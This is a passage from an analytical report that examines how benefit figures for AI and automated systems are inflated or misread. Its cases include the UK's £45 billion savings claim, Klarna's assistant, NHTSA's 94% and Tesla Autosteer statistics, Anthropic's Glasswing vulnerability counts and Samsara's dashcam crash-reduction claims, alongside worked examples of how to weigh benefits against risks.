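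Starmer used bolder wording elsewhere. Horton (2025), in *Keir Starmer presses home AI plans for government*, quotes him describing "up to £45 billion worth of savings and productivity benefits, ready to be realised", although nobody had yet costed the investment these gains depended on.

The wording also changed from "over £45 billion" in the review to "up to £45 billion", which weakened the claim. The review's figure was the low end of a range. The minister's letter gave an upper estimate of £72 billion for the first part, which would bring the total to £82 billion. That fits the review's statement that the benefits amounted to 4–7% of public spending, since the upper figure is about 1.8 times the lower one in both ranges (82 to 46 and 7 to 4). In June 2025 a minister again wrote "up to £45 billion", according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025), which presented the minimum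 as the maximum with no new analysis to explain the change.

By October even critics were describing the figure as savings from AI. Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) attacked the whole sum as a claim about AI. This misrepresented the review, though ministers had done a lot to encourage this reading.

#### How ministers used it

The government had used the Copilot trial to help justify the £45 billion target, but the trial could account for very little of it. Verdict estimated that a year's work by 1,130 civil servants was worth about £50 million, and that giving Copilot to the whole Civil Service might produce £1.25–1.5 billion a year. Even if all of that turned into lower spending, it would be about 3% of the target.

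In November 2025 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, used the figure to defend a different policy, a planned digital ID. An MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked him how using the ID to check people's right to work would save anything, since employers already do the checks themselves. Murray said the Home Office could target its enforcement better, then cited "potentially £45 billion-worth of efficiency savings" from putting AI and other technology into government. The chair objected that he was now talking about the whole of digital transformation. Murray could not tell the committee what the digital ID would cost.

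Ministers went on quoting the £45 billion figure, but they did not budget as if they expected to receive it. According to Parallel Parliament, when the Treasury was asked in April 2025 whether official forecasts included the sum, it described it more carefully, as "long-term potential benefits". The government left the sum out of that June's Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that the efficiency plans published with those budgets came to about £8–9 billion, which he thought much more reasonable.

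The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* has since estimated the potential of AI separately, at £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion is cost reduction. According to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*, the estimate covers only the Civil Service, and analysts used a language model to break 200,000 job descriptions into more than 1.5 million tasks. The £6.3 billion can't be subtracted from the £45 billion, which covers the whole public sector. But if cost reductions made up the same share of the £36 billion for automation, they would come to about £6 billion. Even that would be a potential saving, because job descriptions don't record what a department has saved.

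### Klarna's 700 agents

Companies' claims about their own AI can change in the same ways, and Klarna's changed in both directions. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its OpenAI-powered assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to increase profits by $40 million that year.

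Klarna's announcement combined a count of conversations, a conversion of that count into the work of 700 agents, and a $40 million forecast based on one month. The two-minute average may be partly due to selection. If the assistant answers simple questions and passes hard ones to people, its average will be shorter than theirs even if it is no faster on any given question. Many people repeated the 700 as the number of workers AI had replaced, which Klarna had not claimed.

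In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and had lowered quality as a result. He said Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. The admission of lower quality is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about satisfaction, unless quality had fallen since then or the satisfaction scores did not reflect the problem.

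Klarna kept the assistant, although some commentators then treated the company as proof that AI customer service had failed. In November 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. This saving is more believable than the original forecast because it describes past results, but it is still the company's own figure, and Klarna did not publish a comparison that would let outsiders check it. The assistant could also have cut costs while lowering the quality of service, so an estimate of net benefit would have to include both effects, including the customers who gave up.

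### "94% of crashes are caused by human error"

For years, people used a US crash statistic as a benefit claim, although it wasn't one. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined 5,470 crashes, many of them while the vehicles were still at the scene. They assigned each crash a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. In 2015 NHTSA reported that the critical reason was assigned to the driver in 94% of cases, to the vehicle in about 2% and to the road or weather in about 2%. In the same short report, NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not meant to be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

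The warning matters because each crash got only one critical reason. Suppose a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction where several people have crashed before. The late braking is the last failure, so the crash counts towards the 94%, even if a street light would have prevented it.

NHTSA's own web page on automated vehicles omitted the warning. It stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" and presented this as the reason such vehicles could save lives. Companies developing driverless cars used the figure too. Many readers concluded that removing the driver would remove nearly all crashes. That would not follow even if human error did cause 94% of them, because an automated driver can make mistakes that a person would not.

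In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reexamined the same crash investigations to see which errors a driverless car would avoid. Seeing better than people and never being drunk or asleep would prevent only about a third of the crashes. To prevent most of the rest, companies would also have to program the cars to drive more cautiously than people choose to, for example by slowing down even when a passenger is in a hurry.

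In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, publicly asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure. She argued that it was misleading and excused everyone else responsible for road safety, such as road designers and carmakers. NHTSA later removed the sentence from its page.

The argument was bad, but that doesn't mean driverless cars are unsafe. Waymo's record on the road is much better evidence about their safety, and it doesn't depend on the 94% figure.

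### Citing a study that has gone

Many people can repeat a figure before anybody checks the data behind it, as happened with the paper on AI and materials discovery that MIT disowned in 2025. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. He reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

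*Nature* reported the findings as those of a huge randomised trial. In December the *Wall Street Journal* quoted praise from two leading MIT economists, David Autor and the recent Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. Their reputations made the result more credible to outsiders, but added no evidence. The design also added credibility, because anyone ranking studies by method alone would have put this one near the top.

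In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science took doubts about the study to Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. On 16 May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the research itself. It asked for the paper to be removed from the website where Toner-Rodgers had posted it, and said he was no longer at MIT. It withheld the details, citing student privacy, so outsiders know to disregard the result without knowing exactly what was wrong with it.

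Articles written before then still contain the 44% figure unless someone has corrected them, and some papers have since cited the study as evidence. A reader who finds the number in a review has no reason to doubt it without looking up the original. The withdrawal leaves the question of whether AI speeds up such research where it stood before November 2024.

In other cases the source still exists but is a poor match for the claim. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) lists "documented productivity gains of 15-40%" among AI's benefits. Its source is a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article by Thomas Davenport and Rajeev Ronanki, which describes 152 company projects and a survey of executives. The article did not measure workers' output with and without AI, and it came out more than four years before ChatGPT.

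The review later repeats the range among its own findings, without a citation. Jafari and colleagues present it as a result of their "synthesis" of 88 studies, but they had searched for work on how organisations govern AI, not for measurements of productivity. They add that operational benefits made up 38% of their codes, which shows how often the theme came up in the literature but isn't evidence that the gains are real. Their figures for lower costs also differ. An early table gives 20–35% for routine operations, credited to the same 2018 article, while the findings give 10–30% with no source.

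Some good studies do report gains within the 15–40% range, including the one in which customer-support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Other results fall well outside it, including the trial in which police officers saved no detectable time on their reports. Since the range isn't tied to any job, tool or period, no single result could show it to be wrong. An author can now support it by citing a systematic review of 88 studies, and readers would have to follow two sets of references to discover that the range traces back to a magazine article.

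## How do weak benefit figures affect decisions about AI?

Regulators, buyers and AI developers use benefit figures to decide whether a system's risks are worth taking. If a benefit figure is wrong, the decision can be wrong even when they have estimated the risks correctly.

Someone who weighs an AI system's risks against its benefits is forecasting its net benefit. She subtracts the harm she expects the system to cause from the harm she expects it to prevent, then compares the result with the price and the alternatives.

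### A worked example

Suppose 100 people a year get hurt in some activity. The seller of an AI system says it would prevent 40 of these injuries, and safety reviewers think it would cause 10 to 30 new ones. The table shows the net reduction in injuries per year, where a negative number means more people would get hurt.

| | 10 new injuries | 20 new injuries | 30 new injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prevents 40, as claimed | 30 | 20 | 10 |
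| The system really prevents 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The seller's figure makes the system look worthwhile even in the reviewers' worst case. If the system actually prevents 10 injuries a year, the best outcome is no net change, and the worst is 20 more people hurt every year.

More work on the risks would not have exposed the mistake. If the reviewers had narrowed their estimate to between 18 and 22 new injuries, the system would have looked more certain to be worthwhile, with a net gain of 18 to 22. The true result would have been a net loss of 8 to 12.

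The example also assumes that all injuries are equally serious. If the system prevents sprains but causes broken bones, it could do more harm than good even if the seller's figure is right.

A buyer who picks the product with the highest claimed benefit makes the error worse. Suppose five products would each prevent 20 injuries and cause 25, so none is worth having. Each seller runs an honest but small study, and the results typically miss the true benefit by 10 in either direction. The highest of the five results will average about 32. A buyer who relies on it expects 7 fewer injuries overall (32 − 25), but the product will cause 5 more. With ten such products, the highest result would average about 35. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

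Weak studies are also more likely to produce claims of large benefits. If a product prevents 20 injuries, a study with a typical error of 5 has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing an estimate of 40 or more, while a study with a typical error of 20 has about a 1 in 6 chance.

Picking the highest claim can still be sensible if the products really differ and the studies are equally good, but the buyer shouldn't expect to get the claimed benefit. Suppose the true benefits typically vary by 5 around an average of 20, and the study errors by 10. The best estimate for a product that claims 40 is then

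20 + (40 − 20) × 5² / (5² + 10²) = 24.

### Unequal treatment of benefits and risks

A committee might accept the seller's figure of 40 because it comes with a customer's success story, but dismiss the new injuries as speculative until somebody records one. A more cautious committee might demand a randomised trial before crediting any benefit, but treat one alarming incident as proof of a serious risk. Either committee could in effect make its decision before comparing the evidence, by requiring stronger proof for one side than for the other.

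Giving the benefit as a single number and the risk as a range also distorts the comparison. Readers who see 40 injuries prevented against 10 to 30 caused will notice that the benefit exceeds even the worst-case harm. But if the evidence supports only "between 10 and 40 prevented", the net result could be anything from 20 more injuries to 30 fewer.

The US regulator NHTSA estimated that car models with lane-keeping assistance, which helps a car stay in its lane, were 24% less likely to be in fatal crashes where a single vehicle leaves the road. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 42%. A new feature with the same estimated benefit that also caused fatal crashes equal to 10% of the old total would be worthwhile if the true reduction were 24%, but harmful if it were 2%. A decision-maker who saw only the 24% figure would not know how uncertain the result was.

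Using surrogate outcomes only for benefits also prevents a direct comparison with harms. If the seller counts hazards the system flagged and the reviewers count injuries, subtracting one count from the other gives a meaningless number.

An AI system may benefit some people and hurt others. If it prevents 40 injuries among its users and causes 20 among passers-by, total injuries fall by 20, but the passers-by are worse off and never agreed to the exchange. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a judgment about fairness, however accurate the total is.

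### Tesla's 40%

In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car was on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and, through a component called Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane while the driver watches the road. NHTSA investigated and found no defect. Its *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the case, also states that "the Tesla vehicles crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

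NHTSA had compared how often airbags deployed per mile before and after cars got Autosteer. The agency explained in a footnote that the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. It did not publish the crash counts or the mileage. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the sentence on Twitter the same day. In March 2018, after another driver died in a car on Autopilot, Tesla said the US government had found that the system reduced crash rates by as much as 40% (Insurance Journal, 2018).

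Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that releasing the data could harm Tesla's competitive position. It released the data 641 days after the request, and only because Quality Control Systems had sued. In *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the company repeated the calculation and found that, for most cars, the data did not show the exact mileage at which the car got Autosteer.

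| What the data showed about mileage at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact figure | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0m | 64 | 52.8m |
| One reading before and a later one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7m | 45 | 63.2m |
| Only a reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4m |
| Nothing, so NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5m |
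| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8m | 192 | 235.9m |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a 39% drop in airbag crashes per million miles, from 1.33 before Autosteer (86 / 64.8) to 0.81 after (192 / 235.9). But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before Autosteer. Leaving out those 18 crashes shrinks the drop to 22%.

The 8,881 cars with two separate mileage readings are a bigger problem. They drove about 58 million miles between the readings, and NHTSA left those miles out of the crash rates both before and after Autosteer. The crash rate in this group fell by about 77% if all of those miles came after Autosteer was installed, but rose by about 60% if they all came before. Quality Control Systems found that the missing miles were concentrated in cars with few counted miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA overstated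 the earlier crash rate more than the later one.

Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after they got Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't show that Autosteer made driving more dangerous. Because there were few crashes, the true rise could be anywhere from about 4% to 143%. The data also leave out any cars that owners scrapped after a crash before getting Autosteer. If 19 such crashes are missing, counting them would eliminate the rise. Quality Control Systems itself raised the problem of scrapped cars and said it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy.

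Quality Control Systems went through every group of cars and explained why only 5,714 of the 43,781 could give a reliable rate. Tesla objected that the analysis had dismissed the rest, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. Even complete mileage data would have been confounded, because some of the earlier miles were driven before Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same models and years without Autopilot, but it did not ask Tesla for data on them.

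NHTSA had distanced itself from the 40% figure before the reanalysis came out. In May 2018 it called the calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". It had only wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which might have justified further investigation. A rough calculation is reasonable for that purpose, but the missing mileage undermined this use too, because it inflated the earlier crash rate and so could have hidden the kind of rise NHTSA was looking for. Insurance Journal (2019) reported the agency's response when the reanalysis was published, which was that it would review the work and comment as appropriate.

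It's unclear how much the figure affected NHTSA's own decision. Neither the summary nor the conclusion of its 2017 report mentions the crash rate, and both give the lack of a defect as the reason for closing the case. Quality Control Systems argues that the claim became a policy of tolerating Autopilot crashes, which goes further than the evidence. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, gave Insurance Journal a more plausible account. He described a "back of the envelope calculation" by an overworked agency that became more important than anyone intended. The figure probably had more effect on drivers, who heard that the government had confirmed Autopilot's benefit and had to decide how far to trust it.

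NHTSA later investigated Autopilot in much more depth. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, 13 of them fatal. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with the system. One of the crashes seriously injured someone who had not chosen to use Autopilot, a child getting off a school bus.

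These crashes show a specific danger that Tesla could reduce and that even an accurate overall crash rate would not have revealed. NHTSA said gaps in Tesla's data left it uncertain whether Autopilot raises or lowers that rate, and these crashes don't resolve the uncertainty.

### Counting software flaws

Through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

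The number of flaws found is a surrogate outcome for attacks prevented. Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if somebody confirms the flaw, fixes it and gets users to install the fix before an attacker would have used it. Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of flaws in open-source software that have reached each stage. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
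| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the stages don't form a simple sequence. It acknowledges that fixes measure impact more reliably than confirmed flaws do, and that users may not have installed the fixes.

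The security company VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) sets 217 fixes against all 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also include fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, so the fairest share is probably 629 of the 5,087 they were told about, or 12%. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products in the same post, but Anthropic has at least as much reason to prefer the larger numbers.

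The share of reported flaws with a known fix has risen since May, when Anthropic knew of fixes for 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported (6%), according to Openwall (2026). Anthropic said then that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, that it probably didn't know about some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period can no longer explain the delay for those flaws. Even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws had a known fix more than five months later.

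Maintainers do much of the work of checking reported flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being security flaws. Stenberg confirmed six as minor, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. This is only one project, and outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings that were checked. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic now sends many reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for them. But a count of flaws found leaves out the hours that volunteers spend on false alarms, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

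The public count also understates the benefit, because it leaves out fixes that partners make to their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said that Claude Opus 4.7 had helped patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a security product for business customers. These organisations fixed their own code with their own staff, which avoids the bottleneck in open-source projects. Their results suggest that AI can lead to many fixes when the people who receive the reports have time to act on them.

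VulnCheck points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. The low number could also mean that maintainers fixed dangerous flaws before attackers exploited them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

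### Benefits in a decision to release a model

Glasswing also affects Anthropic's decisions about releasing its models. In the May announcement, Anthropic said it had not publicly released models as capable as Mythos Preview because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and described Glasswing as a way to give defenders an advantage before then.

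Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected that outsiders could not assess this benefit. In June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to totals, which it now publishes in some detail.

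Judging the defenders' advantage by the 37,966 findings would make defenders seem much better prepared than they were. If attackers had got an equally capable model on 2 November and found the same open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers would already have closed 629 of them. Up to 4,458 would still have been open, although some of those reports were probably false alarms.

Anthropic said it would release such models generally once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". This condition concerns the risks, and Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many flaws defenders should have fixed first. Omitting that is reasonable if the safeguards alone make the release safe. If a developer instead argues that the benefits to defenders outweigh a remaining risk, it needs evidence that measures both by the same outcome, such as attacks prevented and attacks enabled. It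 also needs to estimate which flaws defenders could have found with models already on sale, because the benefit of the release is only what it adds to that.

### What governments ask for

Regulators can let companies advertise benefits that nobody has checked. In the US, NHTSA does not require carmakers to validate their public safety statistics or submit them for independent review, according to a letter to the agency from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The senators are arguing for stricter rules, so they aren't neutral, but they also cite NHTSA's description of its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies' safety. A carmaker can therefore follow every reporting rule and still promote a figure that the regulator cannot confirm.

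The Food and Drug Administration examines evidence before a medical device goes on sale, but the census of AI devices found that this evidence seldom includes a trial of whether patients do better.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in different parts of the economy. Overall, the reports discussed benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague.

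A committee may discuss benefits more than harms without being biased, since it may have orders to look for useful applications, and AI may do more good than harm in most of them. The larger problem is that a list of things AI can do is not evidence of benefit. Migineishvili and colleagues give the example of AI systems for managing forests and wildfires, which can help officials understand a large area but offer little to field workers who already know the land. A committee would overstate the benefit if it assumed that the capability helped everyone.

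*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a similar problem in British policing, where there is growing pressure to use general-purpose AI, meaning models such as ChatGPT that can attempt almost any written task. Its promoters say it will save time by drafting reports, summarising intelligence and sorting requests for help. The pressure comes partly from the government's estimate that digital reform could save £45 billion.

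Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI has removed a safeguard that older systems had. To build a program that predicts reoffending, developers must define the task and collect examples with known answers, which also lets them measure how often the program is wrong. An officer can ask a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement without anyone having defined the task or collected such examples. There may also be no agreed standard for a good summary, because a summary can leave out an important fact even if every sentence in it is true.

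This makes both the benefit and the risk hard to measure. Ten minutes saved on a summary is a gain only if the summary is good enough to use. The time saving is also uncertain. In the randomised trial of AI-drafted police reports in the US, officers saved no detectable time. If that result held elsewhere, even a few serious errors could make such a tool a net loss.

Relins and Birks recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. A pause is easiest to justify where an error could send someone to prison or leave a victim without help, and much harder to justify for drafting a rota or a press notice, where an officer can easily spot and correct mistakes. Pausing every use to avoid the dangers of some would give up the benefits of the low-risk ones.

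### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against demanding proof of a system's benefits is that people get hurt while regulators wait for it. If a system would prevent 40 injuries a year and cause 20, each year of delay results in 20 additional injuries. People rarely blame the regulator for these injuries, because they look like the ordinary accidents that happened before. Injuries that a new system causes attract far more attention, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to wait too long.

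How long an organisation should wait for a study before using an AI system depends on how good the existing evidence is. Suppose a system causes 20 injuries a year and prevents either 40 or 10, so its net effect is either 20 fewer injuries a year or 10 more. The organisation can use it for ten years without checking which is true, or wait for a study that gives the right answer and then use the system only if it prevents more injuries than it causes.

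| Chance that the system prevents 40 | Expected injuries avoided by using it now | Expected injuries avoided by waiting | Longest wait that pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100, minus 10 for each year of waiting | 5 years |
| 90% | 170 | 180, minus 18 for each year of waiting | about 7 months |

With a 50% chance, using the system now avoids 10 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 50 injuries on average, so a two-year study is well worth waiting for. With a 90% chance, waiting for the same study would do more harm than good. Waymo's robotaxis are closer to the 90% case on the streets where they already operate, because independent researchers have also found that they crash less than the average human driver. A new product supported only by its seller's claim is closer to the 50% case, or worse.

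The comparison is too favourable to waiting if early use helps the developer improve the system, because a delay would also postpone those improvements. If organisations find it hard to withdraw a system once they depend on it, the comparison makes immediate use look better than it is. An organisation can also avoid much of the dilemma by using the system at some sites while it studies the results.

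Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued to Congress for faster approval of medical AI systems. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) said that clearing a system with the Food and Drug Administration can take months or years and cost nearly $1 million in consultants and other experts. The expense keeps out academic groups and small companies. Yet the resulting evidence is often thin, with many devices tested on small sets of patients from a single hospital. If he is right, patients wait longer for these systems without getting the better evidence that could justify the delay.

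Obermeyer's main example is sudden cardiac death, which kills more than 300,000 Americans a year. Surgeons can implant a defibrillator, a device that stops the fatal heart rhythm, but doctors are bad at predicting who needs one. Many people die without a defibrillator because nobody suspected they were at risk, while two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire. His team has trained an AI system that he says predicts the risk from a heart trace far more accurately than current methods.

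Obermeyer wants the agency to test such systems on new data that represent the whole population, and to clear those that predict well. This would be faster than the current process and probably more informative about accuracy. It would not show that patients live longer, and he acknowledges in a footnote that this takes a randomised trial. He also told Congress that hundreds of Americans would soon die sudden cardiac deaths "preventable with AI", although his team was only starting to test whether the system gets defibrillators to the right people. He has a financial interest in the kind of testing he recommends, which he disclosed, because he co-founded a company that is helping to build a service for evaluating medical AI.

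Weak evidence can also make a good system look bad by overstating its risks. In its later Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 377. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of these, 81 had nothing to do with Autopilot or happened when the system was not fully on, and investigators could not tell what had happened in the other 131. Blaming Autopilot for all 956 crashes would therefore overstate the harm it caused. Even some of the remaining 579 would probably have happened with the driver steering, so a fair estimate of harm, like one of benefit, requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system.

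## How can benefit claims be checked and improved?

A careful reader can check most benefit claims in an afternoon, using only published documents. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Find the first source, meaning the study or model that produced the figure.
2. Name the outcome and the comparison.
3. Find the exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked.
4. Ask which people, sites or periods the figure leaves out.
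5. Subtract costs and new harms.
6. Look for an independent repeat with different data.
7. State a range, and say what each end of it assumes.

### Do AI dashcams cut crashes by 73%?

Samsara sells dashcams and tracking software to companies that run vans and lorries. Its AI detects things like phone use and drowsiness, sounds an alert in the cab, and sends feedback to drivers and their managers. In Salisbury's interview *Samsara* (November 2026), one of the company's executives explains how such technology can cut crashes. International Fleet World's *AI reduces crash rates by 75% across fleets* quantifies the claim.

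The 75% figure comes from Samsara's 2025 Safety Report, which gives a 73% reduction in crash rate that Samsara's press release rounded to "nearly 75%". That reduction is after 30 months, and only for fleets of at least 175 vehicles that used cameras facing both the road and the driver, in-cab alerts, and coaching. Among all Samsara's fleets of that size, the crash rate fell by 37%. The press release also gives 35–40% as typical for customers, so claiming the 75% reduction "across fleets" applies the best group's result to all of them.

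The outcome is crashes per million miles, but Samsara does not define a crash, which could be anything from a scraped bumper to a fatal collision. Crashes are still a better measure than the surrogate outcomes that dashcam sellers often quote, such as phone use and harsh braking. In the same large fleets, phone use fell by 96% and harsh braking, acceleration and turning fell by 69%, far more than crashes did. Surrogates can also be poor guides to danger. Mining, oil and gas fleets had 8% fewer harsh events than the average customer but about twice the crash rate.

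Samsara compared each later month with customers' first full month on its platform, and had no comparison group of fleets without the product. If companies tend to buy cameras after a bad run of crashes, some of the fall in crashes would have happened anyway. But if drivers improved as soon as the cameras went in, the first month would already include some of that improvement, and the comparison would miss part of the benefit.

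Crashes were also falling elsewhere. Toth (2026), in *2025 crash data shows decrease in traffic fatalities for third straight year*, reports that crashes and deaths in Arizona fell each year from 2023 to 2025. Nationally, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts road deaths in the first quarter of 2026 about 4.3% below a year earlier. If fleet crashes had fallen at that rate without cameras, they would have dropped about 10% over 30 months. Allowing for that decline lowers the 37% to about 30% and the 73% to about 70%, so the general trend can't explain much of the larger figure.

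Samsara divided crashes by miles, which adjusts for distance driven, but unless it used data from outside its stated window, its first-month and month-30 rates come from almost entirely different companies. The window ran from January 2023 to June 2025, which is exactly 30 months, so only customers whose first full month was January 2023 could be counted in both rates. Customers who started later had not reached month 30 when the data ended, and those who started in 2022 had their first month before the data began.

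This could make the crash rate fall without any fleet becoming safer. Suppose newer customers average four crashes per million miles and older customers average two. The crash rate would then appear to halve between month one and month 30. The month 30 figure also leaves out customers who cancelled earlier, and the cameras may have helped them least.

The timing of the fall is another reason to suspect a change in the mix of companies. Among fleets with the full package, the crash rate was 51% of its starting level at 18 months, 40% at 24 months and 27% at 30 months. The last drop is about a third in six months, nearly as steep as the drop in the first six, even though Samsara says the worst habits are the easiest to correct early on. A small number of fleets could also make the figures this uneven, and Samsara does not say how many had the full package.

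A separate part of the report uses a better baseline, comparing customers' federal safety scores in the 30 months before and after they adopted Samsara's product. But it leaves out even more, because it gives the results, such as a 43% better score for unsafe driving, for "improving customers". If that means Samsara dropped customers whose scores got worse, the results were bound to be favourable.

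Costs are harder to find. Suppose a fleet of 500 lorries drives 25 million miles a year and has 50 crashes costing $20,000 each, or $1 million. The fleet spends $350,000 a year on cameras, software and coaching. It would be $380,000 a year better off if crashes fell by 73% and $20,000 better off if they fell by 37%, but $150,000 worse off if they fell by only 20%.

Video also has benefits that crash rates don't measure, such as clearing a driver who was wrongly blamed. FleetOwner's *Samsara releases dashcam research showing rapid ROI and risk reduction* describes a Samsara survey of 400 public-sector leaders, who reported recovering the cost within months through fewer claims, lower premiums and avoided litigation. Those are users' own estimates, collected by the seller. The product also has drawbacks for some people who didn't choose it. Drivers have long seen cameras as an invasion of privacy,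 according to CCJ's *Adoption of dual-facing dash cams outpacing forward only*.

The 73% figure is easy to find elsewhere, including in a Samsara handout on the New Mexico legislature's website, but every copy comes from the same analysis. Bell and colleagues (2017), at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, tested an earlier camera system and did have a control group. Risky driving fell more among drivers whose supervisors coached them with the videos, while drivers who only got warning lights in the cab did no better than the control group. This is evidence for coaching, though the study used risky driving as a stand-in for crashes and the system was much less capable than today's.

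Samsara gives no margin of error for the 73%. It gives confidence intervals for the correlation between months on the platform and each outcome, but their width suggests they were calculated from 30 monthly averages rather than from 2,600 separate fleets. They measure how steadily the averages fell, not why they fell. Samsara acknowledges in the report that it found association, not causation, but one of its vice-presidents said "we have proof" in Transport Operator's *Samsara data demonstrates telematics safety benefits*.

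A large fleet that is willing to coach its drivers might reasonably plan for crashes to fall by between zero and 40%. The upper figure is close to the 39% that Samsara reports for large fleets with two-way cameras, and the lower one allows for the possibility that the general trend and the changing mix of customers caused the whole of that fall. Both figures are judgements, and some fleets may well do better. The imaginary fleet would end up somewhere between losing $350,000 and gaining $50,000 a year, so it should try the cameras on some lorries before buying them for all.

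### Testing systems already in use

The same fleet's operator could learn a lot by fitting cameras to half of its lorries, chosen at random. The table shows how much driving the trial would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that crashes are independent and that lorries without cameras have two per million miles.

| True reduction in crashes | Expected crashes without the cameras | Expected crashes with them | Total miles needed |
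|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 22 | 6 | 22 million |
| 37% | 95 | 60 | 95 million |
| 20% | 354 | 283 | 354 million |

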